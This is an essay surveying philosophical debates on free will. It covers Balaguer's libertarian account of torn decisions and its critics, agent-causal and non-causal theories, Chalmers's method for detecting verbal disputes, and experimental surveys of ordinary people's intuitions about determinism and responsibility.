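Suppose Ralph has an offer of a good job in a bad city. He can't tell whether the job matters more to him than the city, and when the deadline comes he accepts, still torn. Suppose also that, at the moment he decided, he had about a 50% chance of accepting and a 50% chance of refusing, and that nothing apart from his conscious reasons and thoughts significantly influenced which he did. Balaguer assumes for simplicity that Ralph's decision was an event in his brain. His argument then goes like this:

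1. The decision was conscious, intentional and purposeful, and it felt to Ralph like something he was doing.
2. It came out of his conscious reasons and thoughts, which caused it without guaranteeing it.
3. Nothing outside those reasons and thoughts had any significant influence on which option he chose once he was torn.
4. So the conscious decision itself was what settled the matter.
5. So Ralph authored and controlled the decision. He did it, and nothing made him do it.

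The indeterminism matters for step 3. Suppose that while Ralph was torn, an unconscious event in his brain had made it 90% likely that he would accept. That event would have partly settled the decision, so Balaguer would call it less free.

Balaguer doesn't think all choices should be undetermined. Campbell describes Balaguer's example of Brandy, who can have salmon, mushrooms or beef for dinner and strongly prefers the beef. Balaguer thinks it is best if her preferences determine what she orders, since otherwise something might happen that she doesn't want. Ralph's reasons, by contrast, are tied, so if anything determines which option he chooses, it must be something other than those reasons.

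Campbell, a compatibilist, grants that Balaguer makes a good case that Ralph has as much control as people whose reasons determine what they choose, but doubts that indeterminism gives Ralph any *more* control. Balaguer reasonably answers that if a torn decision were determined, something other than Ralph's conscious reasons would decide it for him. But excluding other influences doesn't obviously mean that Ralph controls the choice.

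Pereboom presses this point with what he calls the disappearing-agent objection. If Ralph's reasons make the options equally likely, and nothing else favors one of them, then neither Ralph nor anything else settles which one he chooses. Balaguer replies that Ralph's conscious decision settles it, so in at least one good sense Ralph does. He accepts that Ralph may lack another kind of control, in which the agent himself makes one option happen. He claims only that Ralph has an interesting kind of freedom that is worth wanting, and thinks the question of which kind counts as real control is about meaning.

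Kane objects that if Ralph's decision is undetermined in the way Balaguer describes, tiny events in Ralph's brain settle it, rather than his choice. Balaguer replies that these events are parts of the decision, not earlier events that caused it. He compares the decision to a throwing contest that Johnny wins when his last ball goes through a hole in the target. The ball's going through the hole settled the contest, and so did the movement of the particles that make up the ball, but these explanations don't compete.

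This answers Kane's objection, but not the replay argument. If God replayed Ralph's decision a thousand times, Ralph would accept the job in about five hundred of the replays. Balaguer can say that Ralph's conscious decision settled the matter every time, but he can explain why Ralph accepted only by giving reasons that Ralph also had in the replays where he refused. That may be all the explanation anyone can ask for, since Ralph has no overriding reason to choose either option if he decides while torn, and determinism wouldn't give him one.

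Balaguer also doesn't say where Ralph's reasons have to come from. He applies his account only to ordinary torn decisions, and doesn't claim that Ralph would be free if aliens had planted his reasons just before he chose. Strawson would ask why Ralph would be any freer if he had got them from his parents.

### People as causes

Agent-causalists agree with Pereboom that event-causal accounts leave something out. They include Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and, more recently, Roderick Chisholm, Timothy O'Connor, Randolph Clarke and Helen Steward. Most philosophers think "the sun causes sunburn" means that events involving the sun cause it. Agent-causalists think a person's causing a free choice can't be explained this way. In their view, a person isn't the kind of thing that can be an effect, so she can cause a choice without anything having caused her.

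But if Alice herself causes her choice to lie, it isn't clear what her reasons do. O'Connor says that only Alice causes her intention, and that she acts on a particular desire if she forms the intention in order to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we don't explain other events this way. If dry brush helps explain why lightning started a fire, that is because the dryness played a part in causing it, not because the fire had some special feature. Clarke avoids this problem by saying that Alice and her reasons both cause the choice. Her reasons give each option some probability, but she will choose one only if she causes that choice.

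Van Inwagen thinks agent causation doesn't help libertarians answer the replay argument. In a later version of the case, an agent named Marie causes the crucial event in her brain in 30% of the replays and doesn't in the other 70%. Whether she causes it still looks like a matter of chance. Agent-causalists can reply that causing the event is how Marie exercises her free will, so the replays differ because she exercises it differently, not because of luck.

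This is a good reply if agent causation gives people control, but van Inwagen doubts that it does. Balaguer adds that we can still ask why Marie caused the event, and an agent-causalist has no better answer than he has about Ralph. Agent causation names the control that seemed to be missing but does little to explain it.

Many philosophers have also found agent causation mysterious, because nothing else in nature seems to work that way. Steward and others now argue that substances of all kinds cause things, and that causation by substances is just as fundamental as causation by events. If they are right, people are no exception. But then an electron might also be an undetermined cause of what it does, and it clearly doesn't have free will. The difference may be that people act for purposes, but defenders of event-causal accounts can say that too.

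Buchak suggests a different reply, that the proportion of replays in which Alice lies need not converge. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only if an event has the same probability in every trial. He therefore assumes what he is trying to show, that Alice's lying has such a probability. She might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11.

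Buchak doesn't think current physics clearly rules out free choices that lack definite probabilities. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result given that someone makes a certain measurement, but according to the philosopher Alan Hájek, it doesn't give the probability that they will make it. Buchak's reply is harder to defend if decisions are just small physical events of the kind that physicists study. Balaguer also can't use it, because he needs tied options to have definite, roughly equal probabilities.

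### Acts without causes

Carl Ginet, who defends a non-causal account, argues that if earlier events cause a choice without guaranteeing it, whether the choice happens is a matter of luck. He therefore thinks a free choice can't have such causes. On his view, something is a basic action because it seems to the person as if she is directly making it happen.

Ginet accepts that someone could produce this feeling by stimulating the agent's brain, but the resulting event would hardly be an exercise of her agency. It is also unclear how an uncaused act could be done for a reason. In an example adapted from Ginet, a woman has left her glasses in a room where her friend is asleep. She wants the glasses, and she would also like to wake him for company. Ginet says that she goes in for the glasses, and not to wake her friend, if her intention in going in is to get them. But if her wish to wake him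 actually caused her to go in, many philosophers would say that she went in to wake him, even if she told herself that she was going in for the glasses.

Removing the causes doesn't obviously remove the luck either, since an uncaused choice by Alice could still vary from one replay to the next. Ginet would have to say that the choice was up to her because it was her act. Balaguer says something similar about Ralph, but he also links Ralph's choice causally to his reasons.

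### A biologist's version

Kevin Mitchell, the neuroscientist who disagreed with Sapolsky about what determines behaviour, explains free will in terms of evolution. *Free Agents* (Princeton University Press, 2023) describes how living things capable of making choices arose from lifeless matter. Nervous systems allowed animals to learn about the world, predict what would happen and simulate it. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 175 Kevin Mitchell*, the notes to a podcast interview about the book, indeterminism was necessary for free will to arise but isn't necessary for its ongoing exercise.

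Mitchell's later work is closer to the standard libertarian view. He co-wrote *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025), which states in its subtitle that the universe is not deterministic. In *Chance, Choice, and Control* (2025), Potter and Mitchell argue that most versions of the luck objection assume a picture of decision-making that physics and neuroscience give us reason to reject. They think an agent can control an action that is underdetermined, meaning that earlier conditions don't completely fix it.

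*The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on that paper, agrees that evolution has produced agents with real causal powers but disputes that indeterminism makes their actions any more up to them. On Potter and Mitchell's own account, small-scale randomness has to be constrained before an agent can have control. If Alice lies because of her character, wishes and deliberation, it isn't clear why she should want a chance of doing something else.

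Animals could also predict and simulate in a deterministic world, which is a serious problem for Mitchell. His biological account supports the claim that people are agents, which compatibilists already accept, better than the claim that agency needs an open future.

Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, thinks Mitchell's kind of indeterminism doesn't leave enough freedom. He argues that if physics fixes how likely he is to water his dragon tree, he is no less constrained than if physics fixed whether he waters it. This seems too strong, since a fixed probability can leave both options open. But a fixed probability would still limit the pattern of his choices over a lifetime.

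### What would count against each account

Some libertarians think that our experience of choosing is evidence for the indeterminism their view requires. Critics find it incredible that how a choice feels could tell us about the laws of nature. Experience can sometimes tell us about those laws, since someone who feels herself falling can infer that they allow things to fall. But a determined choice might feel exactly like an undetermined one. Balaguer argues in *A dialogue on Free Will* that there is no good evidence either way about whether torn decisions are undetermined in the way his account requires.

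Observations could show that people don't have the freedom an account describes, but not that the account is wrong about what freedom is. These are the findings that would show people lack it:

- **Event-causal accounts:** For Kane, that earlier conditions determine what people choose even when they are in conflict with themselves. For Balaguer, that in every torn decision something other than the person's conscious reasons and thoughts determines which option wins. If it only made one option more likely, the decision would be less free.
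- **Agent-causal accounts:** That earlier events always determine what people choose. If choices merely followed fixed probabilities, this would count only against versions on which agents aren't subject to laws of nature. If choices turned out to be undetermined, it is hard to see what observation could tell a person's causing a choice apart from the choice's happening by chance.
- **Non-causal accounts:** That the actions we call free have causes. Everyday evidence already suggests that many do. Tony goes to the store for chocolate cake because his wife asked him to, and if she had asked for carrot cake he would have bought that. This counts only against versions that say free acts *can't* have causes. The others would be in trouble only if the causes determined the act.

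## Whether the disagreement is about words

Two people can agree about everything that happened when Allison stayed on the sofa and still disagree about whether she chose freely, perhaps because they mean different things by "freely". Hume thought this explained the entire debate, which he said in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* had "hitherto turned merely upon words". He believed that everyone has always accepted both liberty and necessity, in any reasonable sense of those terms. When people call an action free, he argued, they can't mean that it has no regular connection with the person's motives and circumstances. By "necessity" he meant only this regular connection and the predictions it lets us make.

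Some compatibilists reconcile free will with determinism by calling an action free when its causes are inside the person. Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, called this "a wretched subterfuge". He pointed out that we also call a clock's motion free, because the clock moves its own hands without an outside push, so people would seem to be free in much the same way as the clock. William James, in a passage quoted in Balaguer's *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*, complained that compatibilism was a "quagmire of evasion" that had smothered "the real issue of fact". Wright makes a similar complaint about List, arguing that his appeal to agent-level possibilities does not address what worries incompatibilists.

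### A test for verbal disputes

James also came up with the best-known example of a dispute that really is about words, which Chalmers uses to introduce the subject in *Verbal Disputes*. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, so that the trunk always stays between them. People have nothing left to argue about once they see that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

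Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. This can happen even when they use the expression in the same sense. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, borrows an example from Brendan Balcerak Jackson in which an American says that more than seven billion people are alive, and a German replies that there are far fewer. The German thinks the English word "billion" means a million million, as the German word *Billion* does. Both intend to use the word as English speakers do, so they contradict each other, but they don't disagree about the size of the population.

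It can be hard to tell whether two people disagree about a meaning, especially when neither can define the word. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that doesn't need definitions, which he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the suspect term.
2. Look for a sentence without that term that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would settle the original dispute for them.
3. If they find one, and their disagreement about it isn't verbal too, the original dispute wasn't wholly verbal. If they can't find one, it probably was.

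Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed anyone. If astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they may find that they disagree only about how to use the word.

Cohnitz objects to the definition behind this test because it assumes that speakers have beliefs about what their words mean. Children seem to learn to use words before they can make judgements about them. Chalmers anticipates something like this and offers a looser definition, which counts a dispute as verbal if agreeing about the meaning would end it. The test works about equally well with either definition.

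### Two pairs of philosophers

Chalmers applies the test to free will by replacing the phrase with two new terms. "Freedom-1" is the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom-2" is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. Compatibilists and incompatibilists can mostly agree that people often have freedom-1 and that determinism would rule out freedom-2. They may still disagree about something else.

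Peter Strawson and his son Galen disagree about more than the meaning of "free will". Peter defended compatibilism in 1962 by appealing to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which he thought were appropriate whether or not determinism was true. Galen's Basic Argument is supposed to show that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Suppose they both accept that Professor Plum did what he wanted when he killed Ms. White, and that he did not ultimately originate his choice. They would still disagree about whether he was morally responsible.

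The phrase "morally responsible" might be ambiguous too, so we need to repeat the test without it. In a passage that Stephen Morris quotes, Peter Strawson says that being prepared to let offenders suffer is "all of a piece" with attitudes like resentment. Galen denies that it could ever be just to make them suffer without some practical purpose. So they still disagree about how it would be just to treat Plum.

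Chalmers suggests that J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom are a different case. Smart was a compatibilist and a utilitarian who thought the effects of praise and blame justified them. Pereboom rejects basic desert, but he also accepts blame and detention when they do some good. If they stopped using the phrase "free will", it would be hard to find anything they disagreed on about determinism. They might still disagree about the separate question of how harshly the state may treat one person to deter others.

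Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, wrote that if a sceptic accepted his account of when to punish people, the sceptic's position would be "only terminologically different from compatibilism" (quoted by Morris).

Chalmers concludes that whether the dispute over free will's compatibility with determinism is verbal or substantive depends on who is arguing. Hume's diagnosis that the dispute is merely about words seems right about Smart and Pereboom but wrong about the Strawsons. A dispute can also be partly verbal, if the parties mean different things by the same term and also disagree about something else.

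### Which one is really free will?

Someone might accept everything said about freedom-1 and freedom-2 but insist that there is a further question about which of them is *really* free will. Chalmers finds it hard to see what this question could be about, apart from how people use a phrase or think about a concept. He accepts that such questions could have practical consequences. If a prize depended on whether the man went round the squirrel, people would have a reason to care about the answer, but they could find it by studying how people use "go round". The exact location of a particle doesn't usually matter either, but if the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on it, studying language wouldn't help people find it.

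What "free will" *ought* to mean is a different question, and Chalmers thinks it is substantive. Someone who thinks that talk of free will helps us judge actions might want the phrase to mean freedom-1, so that we can say people have free will, while someone who thinks such talk mainly supports retributive punishment might prefer freedom-2, so that we can say they don't.

Two people can have different theories of free will and still understand each other. The philosopher Jeffrey Goodman imagines a disagreement about whether a kleptomaniac acts freely between Greta, a libertarian like Roderick Chisholm, and Hanna, a compatibilist like A. J. Ayer. Goodman thinks they can communicate as long as each is willing to suppose that she is wrong.

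Cohnitz replies that being open-minded isn't enough. Two people who give different, mistaken definitions of "bachelor" can consider examples and discover that they both meant "unmarried man", because they understood the word the same way before they tried to define it. If Greta and Hanna have no shared understanding of "free", they won't make progress by exchanging counterexamples.

Philosophers seem to share some understanding of the relevant words. Many compatibilists gave up the simple conditional analysis of "could have" because of examples like Lehrer's red candy. They would have had no reason to give it up if they had been using the words in their own way. But they haven't reacted the same way to Professor Plum, so the shared understanding may not extend to the cases that divide the two sides.

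### Where the test stops working

The method of elimination has an exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", people who stopped using it couldn't state any of their moral disagreements, but they would still have them. Chalmers thinks something like this happens in English with a few very basic concepts. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist (who judges acts by their results) disagree about whether an act is right. If they stop using "right", they can still disagree about whether people ought to do it. If they also stop using "ought" and every other moral term, they can't state the disagreement, but they still seem to have it.

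He calls a concept "bedrock" if people can have substantive disputes about it that nobody can clarify in more basic terms. His candidates include the moral "ought", consciousness and existence. Most concepts aren't like this. If two people agree about everything else about a vehicle but disagree about whether it is a car, they are almost certainly arguing about a word.

Chalmers mentions that some philosophers might regard "free" as bedrock. This isn't very plausible, because people on all sides explain what they are arguing about in other terms, usually blame or what a person could have done. Chalmers thinks the bedrock concept for van Inwagen and Fischer is what an agent could have done.

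If he is right about them, the test can't settle the dispute over the consequence argument. We could introduce "can-1" for what Allison would do if she chose to, and "can-2" for what she might do given exactly the same past and laws of nature. If determinism is true, both sides can agree that she can-1 go out but can't-2. Van Inwagen could reply that this leaves open whether she *can* go out, in the ordinary sense that we all understand but can't define, and the method doesn't show that he is wrong. But a philosopher who cares about Allison's abilities only because of what they imply about blame can turn to a more basic disagreement.

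### Linguists and astronomers

Balaguer thinks the question "Do humans have free will?" combines two others. One is what free will is, which he treats as a question about the correct definition of a term. The other is which kinds of freedom humans have, where philosophers have stipulated what each kind is. Humean freedom, for example, is roughly the ability to choose and act in line with one's desires. Libertarian freedom requires that a person make at least some undetermined decisions and control them partly because they are undetermined.

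Balaguer argues that only the question of which kinds of freedom we have is about human beings. If we already knew the answer, we would learn something about a phrase, but nothing important about ourselves, by finding out that "free will" referred to one of those kinds.

He compares this to a case in astronomy. Suppose astronomers have found an object called Wilma orbiting the sun beyond Pluto. Two linguists, Carstairs and Caruthers, have different theories about what "planet" means, and Wilma is a planet only if Carstairs is right. But if the astronomers already know how big Wilma is, what it is made of and how it moves, they have nothing to learn about the solar system from the linguists.

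Now suppose that nobody has found Wilma yet, but something is disturbing Pluto's orbit and an astronomer suggests that Wilma is the cause. People ask whether there is a tenth planet (Pluto is the ninth in this example). Caruthers answers that there isn't, because Wilma wouldn't be a planet even if it existed. This may be true, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what is out there. Balaguer thinks that philosophers who try to find out whether humans have free will by analysing the concept are giving the same kind of unhelpful answer.

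| | Astronomy | Free will |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | Is there a tenth planet? | Do humans have free will? |
| The part about meaning | What does "planet" mean? | What does "free will" mean? |
| The part about the world | Does Wilma exist? | Which kinds of freedom do humans have? |

He thinks the dispute about compatibilism is also about meaning. Humean freedom is obviously compatible with determinism, and libertarian freedom obviously isn't, because it requires indeterminism by definition. So the only controversial question is which of them, if either, is free will. Someone could therefore consistently believe that humans have libertarian freedom and that compatibilism is true, if "free will" refers to something less demanding.

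Balaguer thinks conceptual analysis has some use, because a new analysis of free will gives us a new kind of freedom to look for. But he thinks we learn nothing about how people make decisions by arguing about which analysis is correct, whatever makes an analysis correct. Even if "free will" meant whatever kind of freedom people actually have, we would have to find out which kind that was before we could define the term.

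People fairly obviously have most of the compatibilist kinds of freedom, so Balaguer thinks the main factual question is whether they have the libertarian kind. He thinks this depends on whether their torn decisions are undetermined in the right way. He therefore agrees with James that there is an issue of fact that definitions can't settle, though he doesn't share James's contempt for compatibilists.

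### Objections to the division

Michael McKenna's main objection is that it often isn't obvious whether a compatibilist kind of freedom is compatible with determinism. For example, Frankfurt's account relies on identifying with a desire, and J. David Velleman has questioned what that involves. Balaguer replies that this is because the account isn't precise enough yet. He argues that determinism clearly allows identifying with a desire as Frankfurt described it in 1971, but clearly rules it out if it requires an undetermined agent-cause. He gives similar answers about what counts as the "same mechanism" for Fischer and Ravizza, and about Vihvelin's dispositions.

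The disagreement over List's account is harder to explain as one about words. List defines possibility at the level of the agent quite precisely, but Gebharter still argues that it doesn't escape physical determinism. Whether Gebharter's conclusion follows is a question of logic and probability, which we couldn't answer by asking what anyone means by "possible".

Balaguer says that an example like this wouldn't bother him, because he would accept that the question was relevant to which kinds of freedom humans have. This seems fair, but it means that some questions about compatibility could be neither about the meaning of a word nor open to experiment.

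McKenna thinks we can learn about the world by attending to our concepts. Balaguer agrees that this can lead to discoveries, but points out that having a libertarian concept of free will wouldn't give us good reason to think we have libertarian freedom.

Campbell argues that the question of compatibility returns in Balaguer's own theory. Balaguer's claim that indeterminism gives people more control over torn decisions assumes that being determined by outside factors takes control away, an assumption that reminds Campbell of the principles used in the consequence argument. Campbell suggests the name "X-freedom" for authoring and controlling what one does. Since Balaguer allows that Brandy controls her choice of dinner even if her preferences determine it, Campbell concludes that X-freedom is compatible with determinism and that Balaguer is committed to compatibilism.

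Balaguer could reply that we also need to distinguish different senses of "control". He gives this answer to Pereboom's disappearing-agent objection about Ralph's torn decision over the job. He thinks the question of whether Ralph has *real* control is only about what the word means.

He accepts that libertarians can't settle the dispute by defining control in a ridiculously weak way. The freedom he describes has to be worth wanting, and we couldn't learn whether it is from a dictionary or a brain scan. His answer to Pereboom therefore relies on a value judgement that he hasn't reduced to a definitional or empirical question.

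Kane objects that tiny events in Ralph's brain would settle what he does. Balaguer replies that the same would be true on Kane's own account. He also doesn't see why the competing efforts Kane requires would make a decision any freer.

The dispute between Kane and Balaguer is only partly about words. They agree that Ralph could make a torn decision without making competing efforts, but disagree about whether he would then have the kind of control that matters. They also disagree about whether a choice can settle something if its parts settle it, which is a question about how wholes relate to their parts.

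### Whether blame is a matter of words too

Balaguer extends his argument to moral responsibility. We can define "Hume-responsibility" as responsibility that requires only Humean freedom, and "libertarian-responsibility" as responsibility that requires libertarian freedom. If we discovered that humans had the Humean kind but not the libertarian kind, he thinks we would know all the facts about human responsibility, even if we didn't know which kind "moral responsibility" referred to. In his view, the ordinary concept is too imprecise for that question to have a unique answer.

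McKenna objects that if we found out what kind of freedom responsibility requires, and that some people are responsible, we would learn something substantive about how people deliberate. This is true, but if responsibility requires libertarian freedom, it is hard to see how we could be sure that anyone is responsible without already having some reason to think they have that freedom.

A more serious problem is that "Hume-responsible" could mean two things. It might mean only that someone has Humean freedom and meets the other usual conditions, such as knowing what they are doing. In that case, we could know that Plum was Hume-responsible without knowing whether he deserved blame. Or it might mean that someone deserves blame, and needs no freedom beyond Humean freedom to deserve it. But then we couldn't tell whether Plum was Hume-responsible just by finding out what kinds of freedom he had.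 Either way, we would still have to work out whether he deserved blame.

Balaguer considers the question of which kind of responsibility it would be fair to hold people to. He replies that each kind presumably comes with its own kind of fairness, and that asking which is *really* fair could only be asking what "fair" ordinarily means.

Chalmers's test suggests that this is wrong. Two judges could agree about everything that happened in Plum's brain, and agree to stop using the words "free", "responsible", "deserve" and "fair", but still disagree about whether they ought to keep Plum in prison for longer than necessary to protect or deter anyone. If a linguist showed them how people normally use "fair", either judge could accept the findings and ask why those findings should determine how long Plum stays in prison. The judges still have to decide what to do with Plum, whereas astronomers can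 describe Wilma completely without deciding whether to call it a planet.

If "ought" is a bedrock concept, the judges have a substantive moral disagreement, even though they can't restate it in simpler terms. Chalmers finds this plausible but doesn't claim to prove it. Some moral subjectivists would say that once people agree on all the non-moral facts, their moral disputes are verbal and depend on whose preferences they have in mind.

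The disagreement could also be more than verbal even if there is no fact about who is right. Expressivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts, would probably say that the two judges really disagree. Balaguer's later book, *Metaphysics, Sophistry, and Illusion*, defends the view that metaphysical questions break down into empirical questions, logical or modal ones, and ones about which there is no determinate fact. Someone who accepted this could put the judges' question in the last group, and it still wouldn't be a question about the meaning of a word.

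Morris agrees that the real dispute is about desert. He thinks compatibilists and incompatibilists are arguing about words whenever the compatibilist uses "moral responsibility" to mean anything other than the kind that basic desert requires. This goes too far, because people who don't care whether anyone should blame Allison can still disagree about whether she was able to go out. But it is true of many exchanges. Morris points out that Frankfurt doesn't mention desert in his best-known essays on freedom of the will. Eddy Nahmias, another compatibilist, describes free will as a set of capacities for imagining possible actions, deliberating, planning and controlling what one does, and an incompatibilist could agree that people have all of these.

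"Desert" might be ambiguous as well. McKenna thinks most people in the debate are looking for a kind of responsibility that involves desert, but admits he has "no clear sense" of what any of them mean by it. Pereboom and Manuel Vargas both say they are concerned with basic desert, but Pereboom isn't sure they mean the same thing by it.

Morris suggests a thought experiment to make the question clearer. Two people live in a deterministic world. One intentionally does something good and the other something bad. After they die, an all-knowing judge decides what to do with them, and the decision won't affect anyone else's behaviour or welfare. Should the judge treat them differently because of what they did? Morris expects compatibilists who really disagree with incompatibilists to say yes, and incompatibilists to say no.

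The thought experiment removes deterrence and public safety from consideration, but someone who answers "no" isn't necessarily an incompatibilist. People who oppose all retribution would say no even if they thought determinism made no difference. Asking the same question about two people whose choices were undetermined, in whatever way libertarians want, would help. Someone who said yes about them and no about the people in the deterministic world would be treating determinism as the relevant difference. Galen Strawson would presumably say no both times.

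## What ordinary speakers mean by free will

If "What is free will?" is a question about the meaning of a phrase, and ordinary use fixes that meaning, researchers should be able to answer it by asking people. Before anyone had done a systematic survey, philosophers on both sides said they already knew the answer. Robert Kane wrote that "most ordinary persons start out as natural incompatibilists" and that it takes clever arguments to change their minds. William Lycan called compatibilism the default position.

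### The supercomputer and the bank robber

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues tested these claims in *Surveying Freedom* (2005). The four authors were evenly split between compatibilists and incompatibilists. They avoided the word "determinism" because people in early surveys tended to think it meant the opposite of free will.

Instead, they gave a story to students at Florida State University who hadn't studied the free will problem. In the story, a supercomputer in the next century can predict the future with complete accuracy from all the laws of nature and the current state of everything. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6:00 p.m. on January 26, 2195, and he does.

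Most of the students thought such a computer was impossible, so the researchers asked them to suppose it existed anyway. Of 21 students, 16 (76%) said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. In another group, 83% said he was to blame for the robbery. The answers were similar when Jeremy saved a child from a burning building or went jogging, so they probably don't just reflect a wish to hold robbers responsible.

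The researchers asked other groups whether Jeremy could have chosen differently. Most said he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but 62% said he couldn't have chosen not to save the child, and 57% said the same about jogging. These students seem to agree with Frankfurt that people can act freely without alternatives. However, no student answered both questions, so we can't tell whether any individual held this view.

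Because a prediction might not make people think about causes, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, added a story about a universe that keeps restarting from the same conditions with the same laws. Every time, a woman called Jill decides to steal a necklace at the same moment. Two thirds of the students said she decided of her own free will. In a third story, genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Fred keeps a wallet he finds, while his identical twin Barney, adopted by a kinder family, returns one. About three quarters said that both twins acted of their own free will.

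### Universe A and Universe B

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) suspected that the answers depended on how researchers asked the question. They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries. Universe B is the same except that earlier events don't completely cause people's decisions. Over 90% of the students thought our universe was more like B.

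Some students then read that Bill, who lives in Universe A, burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said he was fully morally responsible. Others answered only a more general question, whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for what they do, and 86% said no.

| Study | Story | Question | Answers that fit compatibilism |
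|---|---|---|---|
| Nahmias and colleagues | Jeremy robs a bank | Did he do it of his own free will? | 76% |
| | Jeremy robs a bank | Is he to blame? | 83% |
| | Jeremy saves a child | Did he do it of his own free will? | 68% |
| | Jeremy goes jogging | Did he do it of his own free will? | 79% |
| | Fred keeps a wallet | Is he to blame? | 60% |
| Nahmias and colleagues | Jill steals a necklace | Did she decide of her own free will? | 66% |
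| | Jill steals a necklace | Is it fair to blame her? | 77% |
| Nichols and Knobe | Bill burns down his house (long version) | Is he fully responsible? | 72% |
| | Bill stabs his family (short version) | Could he be fully responsible? | 50% |
| | No story | Could anyone in Universe A be fully responsible? | 14% |

Nichols and Knobe think emotion explains the difference. In a further experiment, both questions were about a particular person. Most students said that a man in Universe A who cheats on his taxes could not be fully responsible, but a clear majority said that a rapist there could be. Most said either man could be responsible if he lived in Universe B. Nichols and Knobe tentatively conclude that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility and that anger stops them from applying it. They also consider whether people may normally judge responsibility by their emotional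 reactions, which would fit Peter Strawson's view.

Emotion can't be the whole explanation, because Jeremy's jogging doesn't make anyone angry. But Nichols and Knobe showed that the same description of determinism can produce opposite answers. When they pointed out the conflict to 19 students and asked which answer to keep, ten kept the general claim that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine kept the judgement that Bill is responsible.

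Nichols and Knobe asked only about responsibility, partly because they think "free will" has become a philosophers' term, so it is unclear what non-philosophers mean when they answer questions about it. If they are right, we can't straightforwardly learn the phrase's ordinary meaning from surveys that use it.

### The question in sixteen languages

All these studies used American students, and some used very few. In *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019) surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. About half read a version of the story about Bill in which he uses a bomb. The others read about Martin, who is wondering whether to kill his friend Adam. Scientists have secretly put a chip in Martin's brain and will use it to change his mind if he decides against the murder. He decides to kill Adam and does so without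 the scientists intervening.

Of the people who understood the stories, 82% said that Martin acted freely, but only 47% said that Bill did. On seven-point scales, people gave Bill an average of 3.3 for control over the killing, but 4.7 for blame and 5.0 for how much punishment he deserved. So people are willing to blame someone they think had little control. This is a problem for anyone who defines free will as whatever control people require for blame.

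Martin's case is based on Frankfurt's, and the researchers take the answers to show that people don't think freedom requires alternatives. But Martin could have first decided to let Adam live, and the scientists would have changed his mind only after that. Someone who thinks freedom requires alternatives might have had that first decision in mind when answering.

In the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, people generally thought Martin was freer than Bill and more to blame. In mainland China, Hong Kong and Indonesia, the researchers found no clear difference in whether people thought the two men acted freely. They suggest that people in Asia tend to explain behaviour by circumstances more than by character. But the stories also differ in length and in the killers' motives, so this explanation may be wrong. Still, if usage fixes what "free" means, the nearest word in another language may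 not mean the same thing.

People who did better on a short test of whether they question their first answer were slightly less likely to say that Bill acted freely. They may have been better at working out what determinism implies, or less inclined to give the answer that would justify punishing him.

### Two ways to misread the story

Nearly a third of the people who read about Bill failed a comprehension check, and Hannikainen and colleagues left them out of the main results. These participants had read that earlier events bring about everything in Bill's universe, but they denied that earlier events had brought about the murder. If so many people misread the story, some answers that seem to support one side may not be about determinism.

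Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, argue that people who answer like incompatibilists often confuse determinism with what they call bypassing, in which a person's desires and decisions have no effect on what she does. If Allison's decisions were bypassed, she would stay on the sofa whatever she wanted. Bypassing would obviously take away her freedom, but determinism doesn't imply bypassing, just as it doesn't imply fatalism.

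To test for this confusion, the researchers asked people whether what someone does in a deterministic universe depends on that person's beliefs and values. Many said it didn't, which the researchers call belief in bypassing. They then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for checking whether one variable accounts for the link between two others, and concluded that this belief largely explains why people deny freedom and responsibility in these universes.

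The reverse explanation is also possible. Someone who thinks that nobody in Universe A really decides anything might therefore say that people's beliefs make no difference to what they do. The wording of such questions also matters, because a person could mean only that beliefs make no *ultimate* difference, since something earlier settled what the beliefs would be. That isn't a misreading, and it is close to what many incompatibilists think.

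Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, accepts that people give these answers but doubts that they have misunderstood the story. When researchers ask about a computer in a deterministic universe, people say its output does depend on its data and code. They also think a person there could crave ice cream and give in, but couldn't crave it and resist. Knobe infers that people hold an extreme form of incompatibilism, on which determinism would rule out ordinary self-control as well as responsibility.

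The comparison with the computer suggests that people can understand a deterministic process well enough when no human is involved. If Knobe is right, their answers are good evidence of what they mean by freedom but poor evidence that incompatibilism is true, since the belief that self-control is impossible in a deterministic universe seems to be a mistake.

*Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite mistake, called intrusion. Most people believe that human choices are undetermined. When they read a story in which everything is determined, they may hold on to this belief without noticing that it contradicts the story. Nadelhoffer co-wrote the original supercomputer study, but he and his colleagues now argue that its results are not reliable evidence that people are compatibilists.

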